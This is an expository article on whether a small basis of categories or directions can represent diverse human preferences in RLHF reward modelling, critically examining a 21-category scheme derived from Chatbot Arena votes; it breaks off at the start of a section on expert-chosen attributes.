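# Compact bases of human preferences: whether a small set of categories can represent diverse judgements and reduce annotation

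## What a preference basis is and how to judge one

Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on *pairwise comparisons*, which record which of two responses to the same prompt a person preferred. They collect many of these records at considerable cost, and the people who supply them often disagree. A *preference basis* is a small shared set of categories, features or reward functions that researchers hope to combine to represent many people's preferences. Each person's preferences are then represented by a short list of numbers, the *personal weights*, which record how much, and in which direction, that person cares about each element of the set.

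A small preference basis is attractive mostly for practical reasons. If a few elements are enough, a developer can see what raters care about and estimate a new rater's preferences from a handful of comparisons. Whether a few are enough depends a good deal on the definition of success, which varies among the published proposals.

### From comparisons to a score

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of responses. The developer uses their choices to fit a *reward model*, which gives a response a score meant to predict human preference, and then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. The procedure makes sense because people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

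The best-known public source of comparisons is Chatbot Arena, a website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It was later renamed LMArena and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one of them, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site reveals which models they were only after the vote. Arena had counted more than 82 million votes by June 2026. LMSYS, the group that ran the site in 2023, released a much smaller early dataset that year, with 33,000 conversations from over 13,000 users (*Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release*).

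Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected much more information per person, but from far fewer people. Their 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, first filled in a survey about themselves and what they want from a model. They then held 8,011 conversations with 21 models, many of them about values or controversial subjects. Participants scored each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and researchers can turn those scores into pairwise comparisons by checking which response scored higher.

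Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, asked for comparisons rather than scores, even though scores carry more information, because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to one grading standard. Later votes on the same site support that choice. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined about 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. People had raised their standards but still ranked the models in the same order.

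Comparisons are expensive. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000, with deliveries that might be spread over six weeks, and expects developers to discard much of the early batches. LMSYS cites an estimate that Meta spent about $8 million on preference data for Llama 2. The expense recurs with each new model family, because the most useful comparisons are between responses from the model being trained or a close relative.

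Each comparison gives the developer a prompt, two responses and a record of which one the rater preferred. Some raters can also mark how strongly they prefer a response (early work at Anthropic used an eight-point scale), but developers generally reduce the answer to a binary signal before they train the reward model. The reason for the choice is not recorded. Someone who picks the shorter of two recipes may like short answers, may have spotted a mistake in the longer one, or may dislike bullet points. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a rater may also reward a confident tone when the answer is wrong. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert lists what a reward model has to combine into one number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, plus the rater's culture and the interface in which the rater worked.

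The standard bridge from choices to scores is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of responses A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. A lead of one point gives 0.73, two points 0.88 and three points 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. To fit a reward model, the developer searches for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all the comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward, and adds that using the model does not imply that human values are literally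 a single number.

Pooling many evaluators' comparisons produces a single score, whoever the evaluators are. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), that score depends on who took part and on the rule the fitting procedure used to combine their choices, so it does not recover a neutral human preference.

### Personal weights on a shared basis

Suppose two responses to a prompt differ only in length, and the shorter one scores 2 units higher on a brevity scale. For a person who gives brevity a weight of +0.5, the shorter response leads by 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they will prefer it. For a second person, who likes detail and gives brevity a weight of −0.5, the shorter response trails by 1 point and the probability is 0.27.

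If we pool the judgements of a rater who prefers shorter responses and one who prefers longer ones, or of a thousand raters of each kind, the shorter response wins half the time. The best-fitting reward model then gives both responses the same score, even though every rater has a preference about length.

With more elements the contributions add up. A person's score for a response is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_K f_K,

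where each f is the amount of one element in the response, the same for everybody, and each w is that person's weight on it. The number K of independent elements is the *rank* of the basis. If the longer response in the example is also 1 unit more accurate, and the first person gives accuracy a weight of 1.5, the shorter response gains 1 point for brevity and loses 1.5 for accuracy. Its probability of winning drops from 0.73 to 0.38. The same person with the same liking for brevity now tends to choose the long answer, and a bare record of the choice would suggest the opposite taste.

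A shared basis could reduce annotation because each person needs only a few weights of their own. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) represents each response by an *embedding*, a list of 4,096 numbers that a language model produces from the text. A scoring rule built from scratch for one person on that embedding needs 4,096 weights, while one built on a shared basis of rank eight needs only eight. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) learns the shared basis once, from many people, and then estimates only the short list of weights for each new person. Its weights cannot be negative, so it can represent a preference for long answers only if the basis has an element that rewards length. *Reward Basis Decomposition* allows both positive and negative weights, as the example above does.

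### What researchers call a basis

In linear algebra, a basis is a set of independent vectors whose weighted sums can produce every vector in a space. Writers on human preferences use the word more loosely, to mean at least three different things.

One kind of preference basis is a *list of named categories*, such as clarity, accuracy or humour. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou, 2025) draws a list of 21 categories from Chatbot Arena. Such a list has the advantage that anyone can read it. But the names alone are not enough to compute a score, which also depends on how much clarity, for example, each response has and how much each person cares about it. The categories may not be independent either, since a clear answer is often concise too.

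In a *set of features that predict choices*, every response, or every pair, gets a number on every feature, and a feature belongs in the set if it helps predict which response wins. Plausible features can fail this test badly. Eldagla and colleagues tried word count on 66,540 held-out comparisons, and it picked the preferred response 50.8 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. They conclude that length does not predict preference in their data. But a pooled figure alone cannot show whether individuals care about length, because the preferences of people who like long answers and people who dislike them would cancel out, as in the example.

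The third object is a set of *unnamed directions in an embedding*. A computer searches the space of 4,096 numbers for a few directions along which differences between responses best account for people's choices. Nobody has to think of the features beforehand, but the search doesn't reveal what the directions mean, and studying each one more closely may not help. For example, one can replace a basis of brevity and warmth with "brief and warm" (their sum) and "brief but cold" (their difference). If everyone's weights are adjusted to match, every score and prediction stays the same. Eldagla and colleagues show that the same holds for any such remixing of their directions. The data determine the space that the directions span and each person's scoring rule, but leave the individual directions arbitrary. It is therefore a mistake to name an individual direction unless some further rule has picked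 it out.

### Three yardsticks

*Label coverage* is the share of stated or inferred reasons that fall under the categories kept. Raters may state their reasons themselves, as PRISM's participants did when they rated statements such as "I chose this response because it was well-written", or the reasons may be a language model's guesses at why raters chose as they did. The figure of more than 89 per cent that Vodrahalli and colleagues report for their categories is coverage of reasons inferred by a model, although their abstract describes it as variation across individuals. Widening the categories easily raises coverage, and a single category named "better answer" would reach 100 per cent.

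*Held-out accuracy* is the share of correct predictions on comparisons that the researchers did not use in fitting, where guessing at random would score 50 per cent. It is a harder test than explaining choices afterwards, because the predictions must be made before anyone looks at the outcomes, and a reason can always be found once the winner is known.

*Personalisation gain* is how much personal weights improve prediction over the *shared direction*, the single set of weights that best fits everyone's comparisons taken together. It is the only one of the three that tests whether a basis captures differences between people.

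The measures give different results even in the brevity example. Suppose three groups of raters all judge pairs in which one response is 2 units shorter, and every recorded reason concerns length.

| Raters | Label coverage | Held-out accuracy, shared direction | Held-out accuracy, personal weights | Personalisation gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone weights brevity +0.5 | 100% | 73% | 73% | 0 points |
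| Half weight it +0.5, half −0.5 | 100% | 50% | 73% | 23 points |
| Everyone votes at random, and a model supplies "length" as the reason afterwards | 100% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Coverage is perfect in every row, including the one where there is no preference to describe. The top row has good accuracy and no personalisation gain, simply because the raters agree. (Accuracy stops at 73 per cent, even with the correct weights, because the choices themselves are noisy.)

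Real data can look very like the top row. On Community Alignment, a collection of comparisons from five countries, Eldagla and colleagues found that fitting a basis raised held-out accuracy by about 3 percentage points over their starting off-the-shelf reward model, from roughly 64 to 67 per cent. When they set all the personal terms to zero, leaving only the shared direction, accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a point. Almost all of the improvement therefore came from a better account of what the raters had in common, though the first result alone could easily be mistaken for a success of personalised modelling. Eldagla and colleagues caution that the second result covers only what their method could recover from that embedding and that amount of data, and that weaker or differently encoded individual tastes may still be there.

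### Eigenfaces and the Big Five

Vodrahalli and colleagues argue that a small basis of preferences should not be surprising, citing two respected precedents for the idea that a few elements might capture human variety.

The *eigenfaces* come from work on face recognition that Matthew Turk and Alex Pentland published in 1991. Their method treats each photograph as a list of pixel brightnesses. It computes the average of many aligned photographs of faces and subtracts that average from each one. A standard calculation, principal component analysis, then finds the directions in which the remaining differences are largest. Each direction, printed as an image, looks like a ghostly face. The average plus a weighted sum of a few dozen of these images gives a fair likeness of most people in the collection, and a computer can recognise a person by the weights.

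The *Big Five* are the personality traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Psychologists arrived at them largely through *factor analysis*. Give some thousands of people the same hundred statements, such as "I enjoy parties" or "I keep my desk tidy", and ask how far each one applies. Then compute, for every pair of statements, whether people who agree with one tend to agree with the other. A hundred statements yield 4,950 such correlations. Factor analysis tries to account for all of them with a few unobserved quantities, on the assumption that

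a person's answer = loading₁ × trait₁ + loading₂ × trait₂ + … + error.

Each statement's loadings are the same for everyone, and only the trait values vary from person to person. A preference basis has the same form, with responses in place of statements and personal weights in place of trait values. As with the unnamed directions, the weakness is that remixed factors fit equally well. Analysts therefore rotate the factors until each statement depends mainly on one of them before naming them. The case for five traits in particular rests on similar factors reappearing in new samples of people and new sets of statements.

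Both precedents remove the average before looking for structure. Nearly all faces have two eyes, so "has two eyes" is not an eigenface. A preference for accurate answers may similarly be too widely shared to distinguish people. In Kirk and colleagues' PRISM survey, participants rated the importance of factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with fairly little spread. Their average rating for whether a model should reflect their own values was 54, with a standard deviation of 26. Factuality matters more to people, but they differ much more on whether a model should reflect their values. A count of the most common reasons would rank factuality first and would not show this difference.

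The precedents also depend on measuring everybody in the same way. Every photograph has the same grid of pixels, and every respondent answers the same statements. On Chatbot Arena, each visitor brings their own prompts, and the roughly 240,000 votes that Chiang and colleagues had collected by January 2024 came from about 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. Nobody can work out from three votes on unrelated prompts whether people who like terse code also like plain prose, and claims about traits depend on such correlations. An embedding helps somewhat, because it places responses to different prompts in a common space and so makes one person's choices comparable with another's, but each person must still make many choices. The Community Alignment raters in the study by Eldagla and colleagues had a median of 225 comparisons each.

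PRISM's survey comes closest to the psychologists' kind of data, since all its participants rated the importance of the same attributes. Kirk and colleagues found clusters in these ratings, with values, creativity and diversity in one and factuality, fluency and helpfulness in another. But how important participants rated an attribute in the survey correlated only weakly with how much weight they gave it when explaining an actual choice. The conversations, the models or the design of the task may partly explain this. Until the cause is known, a clear set of traits in what people say they want from a model is weak evidence about which response they will pick.

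## Twenty-one categories drawn from Chatbot Arena

PRISM's organisers asked their participants for reasons. Vodrahalli and colleagues started from votes that came without reasons and had a language model supply them. Their March 2025 paper presents an easily read list of 21 categories and a headline figure of 89 per cent, which needs more explanation.

### From votes to categories

The votes come from the early Chatbot Arena release, which LMSYS gathered between April and June 2023. It holds 32,980 comparisons among 20 models, according to *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026). Vodrahalli and colleagues removed ties, conversations in languages other than English, and conversations with more than one user message. The last filter helped ensure that votes were based on the two responses themselves rather than on earlier parts of the conversation. The filters left 18,319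 comparisons, about 56 per cent of the total.

They then showed OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt and its two responses, told it which response the user had preferred, and asked for the most likely "stylistic" reasons. GPT-4o returned a few short preferences, more detailed versions of each, a list of topics, and a sketch of a person who might have voted that way. The researchers released the sketches but did not use them. One detailed preference was "Single-line lambda function", a very compact way of writing code, which came under the short preference "conciseness".

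The word "stylistic" in that prompt steers the model away from substance. Accuracy is on the list anyway, but other substantive reasons may be missing. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) found that Arena users tend to vote against refusals. None of the 21 categories is specifically about refusals, though GPT-4o could have assigned such a vote to "helpfulness" or "follows instructions".

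The prompt also required GPT-4o to phrase every preference as wanting *more* of something, because a label such as "length" would leave open whether the user liked long answers or short ones. As a result, users cannot register a dislike directly. If a user finds jokes irritating, that preference appears under another heading, perhaps tone or focus, rather than as a negative score on humour.

After basic tidying of the text, the researchers had 4,469 distinct preferences and 3,012 distinct topics, many of them near-synonyms. They gave these back to GPT-4o in random batches of fewer than 250 and asked it to merge similar ones, with examples such as "brevity" becoming "concise". Repeated rounds reduced the preferences to 230 and the topics to 74. The researchers then kept only those that appeared in at least 1 per cent of the comparisons, which left 21 preference categories and, by coincidence,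 21 topics.

| Category | Share of comparisons | Distinct preferences merged into it | Most common in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 48.22% | 474 | Computer science and AI; engineering |
| Thoroughness | 39.16% | 414 | Politics; agriculture and food |
| Accuracy | 28.53% | 248 | Sports; history |
| Concise | 15.32% | 28 | General knowledge; sports |
| Relevance | 15.13% | 202 | General knowledge; arts and humanities |
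| Engagement | 11.15% | 237 | Writing; creativity |
| Innovation | 5.18% | 96 | Writing; creativity |
| Practicality | 4.09% | 73 | Creativity; career development |
| Informative | 4.08% | 20 | Natural sciences; sports |
| Diversity | 3.16% | 160 | Agriculture and food; social sciences |
| Comprehension | 3.14% | 119 | Social sciences; psychology |
| Organisation | 2.92% | 94 | Education; writing |
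| Follows instructions | 2.69% | 165 | Writing; business |
| Customisation | 1.71% | 37 | Agriculture and food; psychology |
| Concentration | 1.68% | 122 | Creativity; politics |
| Helpfulness | 1.65% | 41 | General knowledge; career development |
| Humour | 1.38% | 15 | Arts and humanities; culture |
| Context | 1.32% | 47 | Culture; politics |
| Environment | 1.30% | 30 | Language; writing |
| Direction | 1.16% | 92 | Health; psychology |
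| Efficiency | 1.13% | 38 | Writing; psychology |

Most comparisons have two categories, so the shares add up to 194 per cent. A few of the category names are misleading. For example, the examples under "environment" are about tone ("Tone and Reassurance"), and "concentration" means that the answer stays focused.

The number 21 depends a good deal on the 1 per cent threshold. A cut-off of 2 per cent would have left 13 categories, and one of 5 per cent would have left seven. There is no obvious gap at 1 per cent to justify stopping there. Vodrahalli and colleagues do not report whether the list would be the same if another model wrote the reasons or if the batches were in a different order, so it is hard to say how much of it reflects the users' preferences and how much reflects the way GPT-4o names things.

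Letting a model name the reasons freely has one clear advantage, which is that it can turn up things nobody thought to look for. The alternative is to fix the headings first. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) also has GPT-4o infer why annotators chose as they did, but under five set headings (style, tone, harmlessness, background knowledge and informativeness), with one of five options to pick under each. That method will never discover a sixth heading. But it does record something under every heading for every comparison. When GPT-4o writes a free list and leaves out humour, the two responses may have been equally funny, or the model may simply have stopped after two reasons. (A similar pipeline, Inverse Constitutional AI, turns comparisons into a short list of written principles.)

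### One list, many topics

The mix of categories changes a lot with the subject. Vodrahalli and colleagues report that in computer science and AI, users care most about accuracy, clarity, thoroughness and conciseness, while humour and engagement hardly appear. In the arts and humanities, engagement, innovation, humour and diversity (considering several viewpoints) become more common. The four big categories still appear there, but less often than they do on average.

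So the overall ranking depends on what visitors to the site asked in the spring of 2023. Engineering and technology made up 27 per cent of the comparisons and computer science and AI another 10 per cent, against 3.5 per cent for writing and literature. The top four would have been different if most of the questions had been about writing and literature.

Some of the entries in the last column of the table are also based on very little data. Agriculture and food accounts for 0.55 per cent of the comparisons, about 100 votes, and general knowledge for about 125. These two, along with creativity and leisure, fall below the 1 per cent threshold that topics supposedly had to pass. The published topic shares add up to exactly 100 per cent, so the researchers evidently counted each comparison under only one topic when calculating them. They may have applied the threshold earlier, when a comparison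 could still have several topics.

The meaning of a category also shifts with the topic. "Concise" in computer science often refers to compact code as well as short replies. "Direction" covers step-by-step instructions for running a program in one topic and advice on making a decision in another. A single weight per category may therefore describe a person poorly, since a programmer who wants a one-line function may want a long bedtime story. If tastes differ by topic, each person could need a weight for every category in each of the 21 topics, or as many as 21 × 21 = 441 weights instead of 21, and the basis would no longer be compact.

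Vodrahalli and colleagues are more hopeful. They suggest that fewer than 21 categories may be enough once the topic is known, because most topics use only some of them. That could well be true of the labels, but for people it depends on whether someone's taste in one topic predicts their taste in another. Testing this would require several votes from the same person in several topics.

### What is 89 per cent of what?

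Vodrahalli and colleagues use "over 89 per cent" for three different quantities, which could be equal only by coincidence. It is a share of preference variation across individuals in the abstract, of the 4,469 distinct preferences in the account of the method, and of the original dataset in the caption to the pipeline diagram.

On a plain reading, the published tables rule out the share of distinct preferences. The third column of the table above totals 2,752, which is 62 per cent of 4,469. The remaining 1,717 preferences must have been in the 209 categories that the threshold removed.

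The figure of 89 per cent most likely counts every mention of a preference, not just the distinct ones. "Concise" contains only 28 distinct preferences but applies to about 2,800 comparisons, so each preference appeared around 100 times on average. "Direction" has 92 distinct preferences for only about 210 comparisons. The phrases that GPT-4o used repeatedly are mostly in the large categories, so a count of mentions should be much higher than 62 per cent.

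The reported figures are consistent with one another. The 21 categories supply an average of 1.94 labels per comparison. If that is 89 per cent of all labels, the average comparison has 1.94 / 0.89 = 2.18 labels, which agrees with the researchers' remark that most comparisons have two. The 1,717 preferences in the discarded categories would then account for about 4,400 mentions, or two to three each, which is roughly what one would expect of rare phrases.

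Alternatively, the researchers may have left some entries out of the total. The clustering prompt let GPT-4o flag an entry as a mixture of several preferences instead of assigning it to a group. If flagged entries were excluded, 2,752 could be 89 per cent of a total of about 3,090. But that would mean excluding nearly 1,400 entries, which Vodrahalli and colleagues do not mention. Weighting by frequency seems more likely, though they do not confirm it.

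On that reading, the 21 categories cover 89 per cent of the reasons GPT-4o gave, counting repeats. This is a respectable result about GPT-4o's vocabulary. The share of *comparisons* with at least one of the 21 labels would be higher still. If 11 per cent of labels fall outside the list and a comparison has two independent labels, both will fall outside only about 1 per cent of the time.

The claim about variation across individuals is of another kind altogether. Let x_u be a list of numbers recording how strongly person u favours each possible quality, x̄ the average of those lists over everybody, and x̂_u the best approximation to x_u that the basis allows. The share of variation that the basis captures is

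1 − Σ‖x_u − x̂_u‖² / Σ‖x_u − x̄‖²,

where both sums run over all the people. The denominator measures how much people differ from the average, and the numerator measures how much of that difference the basis misses. If everybody wants clear answers, equally strongly, and nothing else, a single category covers every reason, but the denominator is zero because there is no variation to capture.

Computing this quantity for Chatbot Arena would require an estimate of x_u for each user. The release includes an anonymous identifier for every user, so a researcher can group the votes by person, but there were only about two and a half votes per user even before Vodrahalli and colleagues removed nearly half of the votes. Their pipeline never groups votes by person. In an appendix, they describe the most common reasons as the "mean preferences of a generic person", whereas Turk and Pentland subtracted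 the mean from their photographs before looking for eigenfaces.

### Asking other people to explain the votes

Vodrahalli and colleagues checked GPT-4o's reasons against human judgement. They recruited 50 English-speaking residents of the United States through Prolific, a website for finding study participants, and paid them $12 an hour. Each rater got 20 tasks, for a total of 1,000. In each task, raters saw a question from Chatbot Arena with its two responses and were told that most people preferred Response 1, though in the dataset one visitor had voted for it. They then ticked every reason that might explain the preference.

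There were six boxes. The last was "other reason(s)". The other five held detailed reasons that the researchers had sampled from GPT-4o's output:

- a reason that GPT-4o had written for this very comparison;
- a reason from the same category and the same topic;
- a reason from the same topic;
- a reason from the same category, on any topic;
- a reason from anywhere in the data.

Raters ticked the reason written for the comparison more than 70 per cent of the time. Three language models given the same test (GPT-4o itself, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.7) ticked it more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the difference to noise in human answers. Raters also ticked reasons borrowed from other comparisons in the right category more often than random ones, even when both came from the same topic. This is good evidence that the categories are meaningful, because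 if "concise" were an arbitrary set of phrases, a phrase from one comparison would not help explain another.

The next inference is much weaker. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that the 21 categories together cover over 90 per cent of "all real human preferences", because raters ticked "other reason(s)" only 8.35 per cent of the time. But the raters saw five sampled phrases, not the 21 categories. GPT-4o had tailored one of the phrases to the case being judged, and raters could tick as many as they liked. Leaving "other" unticked therefore shows only that a rater found at least one phrase good enough.

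The researchers' own sample question shows how low that bar could be. A user asks for three concise statements that are true of both cars and computers. Two of the five reasons offered are that the answer is brief (one is worded "short and to the point"). The other three are its calm tone, its summary of a sonnet and its attention to the needs of a particular project, although the request involves neither a sonnet nor a project. Anyone who reads the question will tick one of the boxes about brevity. A rater who thought Response 1 won because its statements were more interesting could only express that by choosing "other", and might well tick "short and to the point" as well, since it is true.

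The sampling is also a problem. To fill the boxes, the researchers first picked one of a comparison's existing categories. A comparison whose reasons all fell outside the list would have had no category to pick, so the test seems to have excluded the cases most damaging to the claim of coverage.

Hindsight is another problem, because both GPT-4o and the raters knew which response had won before they looked for a reason. Language models can find reasons for either side. *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (2025) uses this ability by having a model describe one user who would prefer the chosen response and another who would prefer the rejected one. If a model can write a sensible reason for either outcome, such a reason is weak evidence of why one response won. A simple control would be to tell half the raters, falsely, that Response 2 won, offer them reasons that GPT-4o wrote on the same false premise,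 and see whether they also tick those 70 per cent of the time.

An even better approach is to ask voters for their reasons, as *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did. On its site, users submit a dataset and a question, then compare two complete analyses by anonymous models. Voters could tick their reasons from seven boxes, and did so for 1,751 of 2,038 votes. They ticked "more complete" in 60.9 per cent of those votes, "more accurate" in 48.5 per cent and "better charts" in 31.8 per cent. "Faster" was the least common of the named reasons, at 11.1 per cent.

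Completeness and accuracy are also near the top of GPT-4o's list, where completeness is called thoroughness, and this gives some support to the 21 categories. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because one set is for long data analyses and the other is for chat replies, and because the seven boxes did not include clarity, GPT-4o's most common reason.

Voters' own reasons don't settle the matter either. Sun and colleagues had three language models judge 500 of the same pairs. In 37 of these, the models agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. The human voters had chosen the more correct report in only 40.5 per cent of those cases, while the three models chose it in 68 to 78 per cent. The sample is small, and correctness was judged only by the models. Still, some voters may sincerely tick "more accurate" for the report with the nicer charts. A model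 that infers people's reasons could make the opposite mistake, attributing to voters the emphasis on rigour in its own judgements.

### What would make the list a basis?

The 21 categories overlap. They were never meant to be independent, unlike the elements of an algebraic basis, whose independence gives each vector exactly one description in terms of them. "Engagement with Humor" is an example under engagement, although humour is also a category. "Relevance and Accuracy" is an example under relevance, and "Contextual and Organizational Clarity" is an example under clarity, although context and organisation are categories too.

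The trouble with overlap appears as soon as somebody tries to estimate personal weights. Suppose that "thoroughness" and "informative" always get the same score f, because a thorough answer is an informative one. A person with weights 1 and 0 on the two categories gives a response 1 × f + 0 × f = f points. A person with weights 0 and 1 also gives it f points, and so does a person with weights of 5 and −4. No number of comparisons will tell these people apart, because they make all the same choices. Real categories overlap only partly, so the weights are not completely undetermined, but the estimates swing about and need more data to settle. (Even independent directions can be remixed without changing any prediction, which is a separate problem.)

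Conciseness and thoroughness often conflict, so a positive weight on one looks much like a negative weight on the other. GPT-4o's labels record only a preference for more of a quality, so they would put two people at opposite ends of a single scale into two different categories.

Overlapping categories can still be useful, since many good prediction models have correlated inputs and a statistician can merge categories or penalise large weights. But because of the overlap, the number of categories does not give the rank. The 21 categories might contain a dozen independent elements or five. Nobody can find out from the labels alone, because they record only why one response beat another, not how clear or funny each response was.

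To test the list as a preference basis, one would therefore score both responses on every category with the vote hidden, and then measure held-out accuracy and the personalisation gain. Vodrahalli and colleagues did none of this. They leave describing users as combinations of the 21 categories to future work, and say it would allow "rapid alignment of models to new users". They do not measure how many comparisons each new user would have to make, or whether the list reduces annotation. Their pipeline adds labels to 18,319 existing human judgements.

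Other researchers have carried out parts of the test. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (Li, Ganti and colleagues, 2025) used 1,367 mathematical and logical questions from the same Chatbot Arena release and 80 questions from MT-Bench, a smaller set of test questions with human votes. The researchers had language models score the responses on 12 attributes, then trained a predictor of the human votes on those scores and measured how much each attribute influenced its predictions. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the most influential attributes for most of the models that did the scoring. The paper defines plausibility as whether an explanation sounds right, regardless of whether it is true. A list of stated or guessed reasons would be unlikely to include that, since few people would give it as their reason. But the study pools all the voters, so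 it too has no personal weights.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts* (2025) has a model propose reasons for each user's past choices, verify them, and write a description of the user from the reasons that pass. Prompts built this way made a language-model judge 4.4 per cent more accurate at predicting Chatbot Arena users' preferences, so inferred reasons can help predict a person's later choices. But the descriptions are free text written separately for each user, so the result doesn't show that a short shared list would also improve predictions. Eldagla and colleagues tested weights on a shared basis, using unnamed directions instead of categories, and found no gain.

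### Rankings by category

Vodrahalli and colleagues also used the categories to rank models. Arena-style leaderboards use Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses into scores. They computed separate Elo ratings for each category, using only the comparisons GPT-4o had labelled with it. GPT-4 came first overall but third for conciseness, behind GPT-3.5 Turbo and the small model Alpaca 13B. PaLM 2 came sixth overall and fourteenth for conciseness.

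The printed ranking has Claude 3.5 Sonnet second overall and Claude 3.5 Haiku third, but Anthropic released both in 2024 and the votes are from the spring of 2023. In LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Updates (Week 4)* (2023), Claude-v1 is second and Claude-instant-v1 is third, so the printed ranking almost certainly mislabels these two models. The error does not affect the method, but anyone who quotes the table should correct the names.

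The rankings for rare categories are based on few votes. Humour applies to about 250 comparisons, so each of the 20 models appears an average of about 25 times. Alpaca 13B's first place for concentration is based on about 310 comparisons. The table of rankings gives no margins of error.

The conciseness ranking shows which model tends to win when brevity explains the vote, which is not enough to identify the best model for someone who wants answers that are both short and correct. Suppose that Alpaca gives a short, wrong answer and loses to a long, correct one. GPT-4o will probably label the vote "accuracy" or "thoroughness", so the loss doesn't enter the conciseness ranking. When Alpaca wins with a short, correct answer, the win does enter. A terse model's wins can therefore count towards conciseness while many of its losses count towards other categories.

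Sun and colleagues' ratings for each reason have the same limitation, because voters attached their reasons to the winner. The ratings do confirm that the order of the models changes with the reason when people state it themselves. Claude Opus 5 ranked first overall and for completeness and charts, while GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first for accuracy and report quality.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by having models score both responses on each attribute and awarding the win to the higher score, regardless of the human vote. Every comparison therefore counts for every attribute, but the winner depends only on the judging models' opinion. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude-v1 took the top three places on both sets of questions, though the order varied by attribute and Claude-v1 did badly on repetition. On MT-Bench, GPT-3.5 Turbo beat GPT-4 on arithmetic.

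### Training on one category at a time

The second application is the most persuasive part of the paper. Vodrahalli and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2 7B and Ministral 8B, separately on the comparisons in each category, keeping half back for testing. They used Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the preferred response in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one, without a separate reward model.

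Training on the comparisons that GPT-4o labelled "concise" made Qwen2's answers to the test prompts about 60 per cent shorter. Length can be counted, so this result does not depend on any model's opinion. It shows that a model can learn whatever the label picks out.

For the other categories, the researchers used a language model to check each answer for three desired and three undesired traits. The score was the number of desired traits present minus the number of undesired ones, on a scale from −3 to 3. They report a significant improvement for nearly 40 per cent of the preferences. However, their table of significant changes lists 14 gains and three losses across 42 training runs (21 categories with two models each). Gains make up 33 per cent of the runs, and the figure reaches 40 per cent only if the losses are counted too.

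The gains ranged from 0.12 points for helpfulness to 0.74 for conciseness, both with Ministral. Conciseness, engagement and humour improved in both models. Qwen2 became worse at following instructions after training on the comparisons labelled "follows instructions", and Ministral became worse at clarity and direction after training on the comparisons labelled with those categories.

Vodrahalli and colleagues suggest that some categories had too few examples, that they did not tune the training settings for each category, and that their light form of training suits style better than facts. The shortage of examples cannot be the main reason, because neither model improved on clarity, thoroughness or accuracy, the three largest categories, with roughly 2,600 to 4,400 training comparisons each. Both models improved on humour, which had about 125.

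The distinction between style and facts accounts for accuracy but not really for clarity, for which two other explanations seem plausible. The models may already have been about as clear as the judge could recognise, leaving little room for improvement. Or "clarity" may be too broad a label. GPT-4o gave it as a reason for nearly half of all votes, so training on those votes is not very different from training on a random half of the data. Training on an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons would have helped to separate these explanations, but the paper reports only scores before and after training.

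This pattern is a problem for the idea of a compact basis. The categories that contribute most to coverage are the ones that training could not move, and most of the categories that clearly work as separate controls have few labels. Humour, innovation and diversity together contribute less than a tenth as many labels as clarity, thoroughness and accuracy do.

The experiment also did not test alignment with individual users. Vodrahalli and colleagues describe this work as helping to achieve that, but they trained each model on votes from many people who had one inferred reason in common. The judge then checked whether the answers had become more concise or more humorous, but no user who likes humour was asked whether the new answers were better.

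### Would the list come out the same today?

No published study appears to have repeated the pipeline or replied to it in detail. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) describes a later release from the same site that could be used for a second attempt, with 135,634 judgements of 53 models from April to July 2025. Anyone repeating the pipeline would have to decide again how to handle ties, which make up 27.5 per cent of those judgements.

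Comparisons between stronger models would probably produce a different list. Vodrahalli and colleagues attribute part of the demand for clarity, thoroughness and accuracy to the wide range of models in the 2023 data, many of them weak. When one answer makes sense and the other doesn't, voters choose the clearer one, whatever their other preferences. When two strong models both give clear and correct answers, voters have to choose on other grounds, such as tone, length or humour. These are the smaller categories in the 2023 list, and probably the ones on which people disagree.

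## Attributes chosen by experts and criteria written for each prompt

Vodrahalli and colleagues used a model to find their categories in the data. An older and simpler approach is to choose a few attributes in advance, score both responses on each one, and use a regression to estimate how much each attribute matters.

### Thirteen features and a regression

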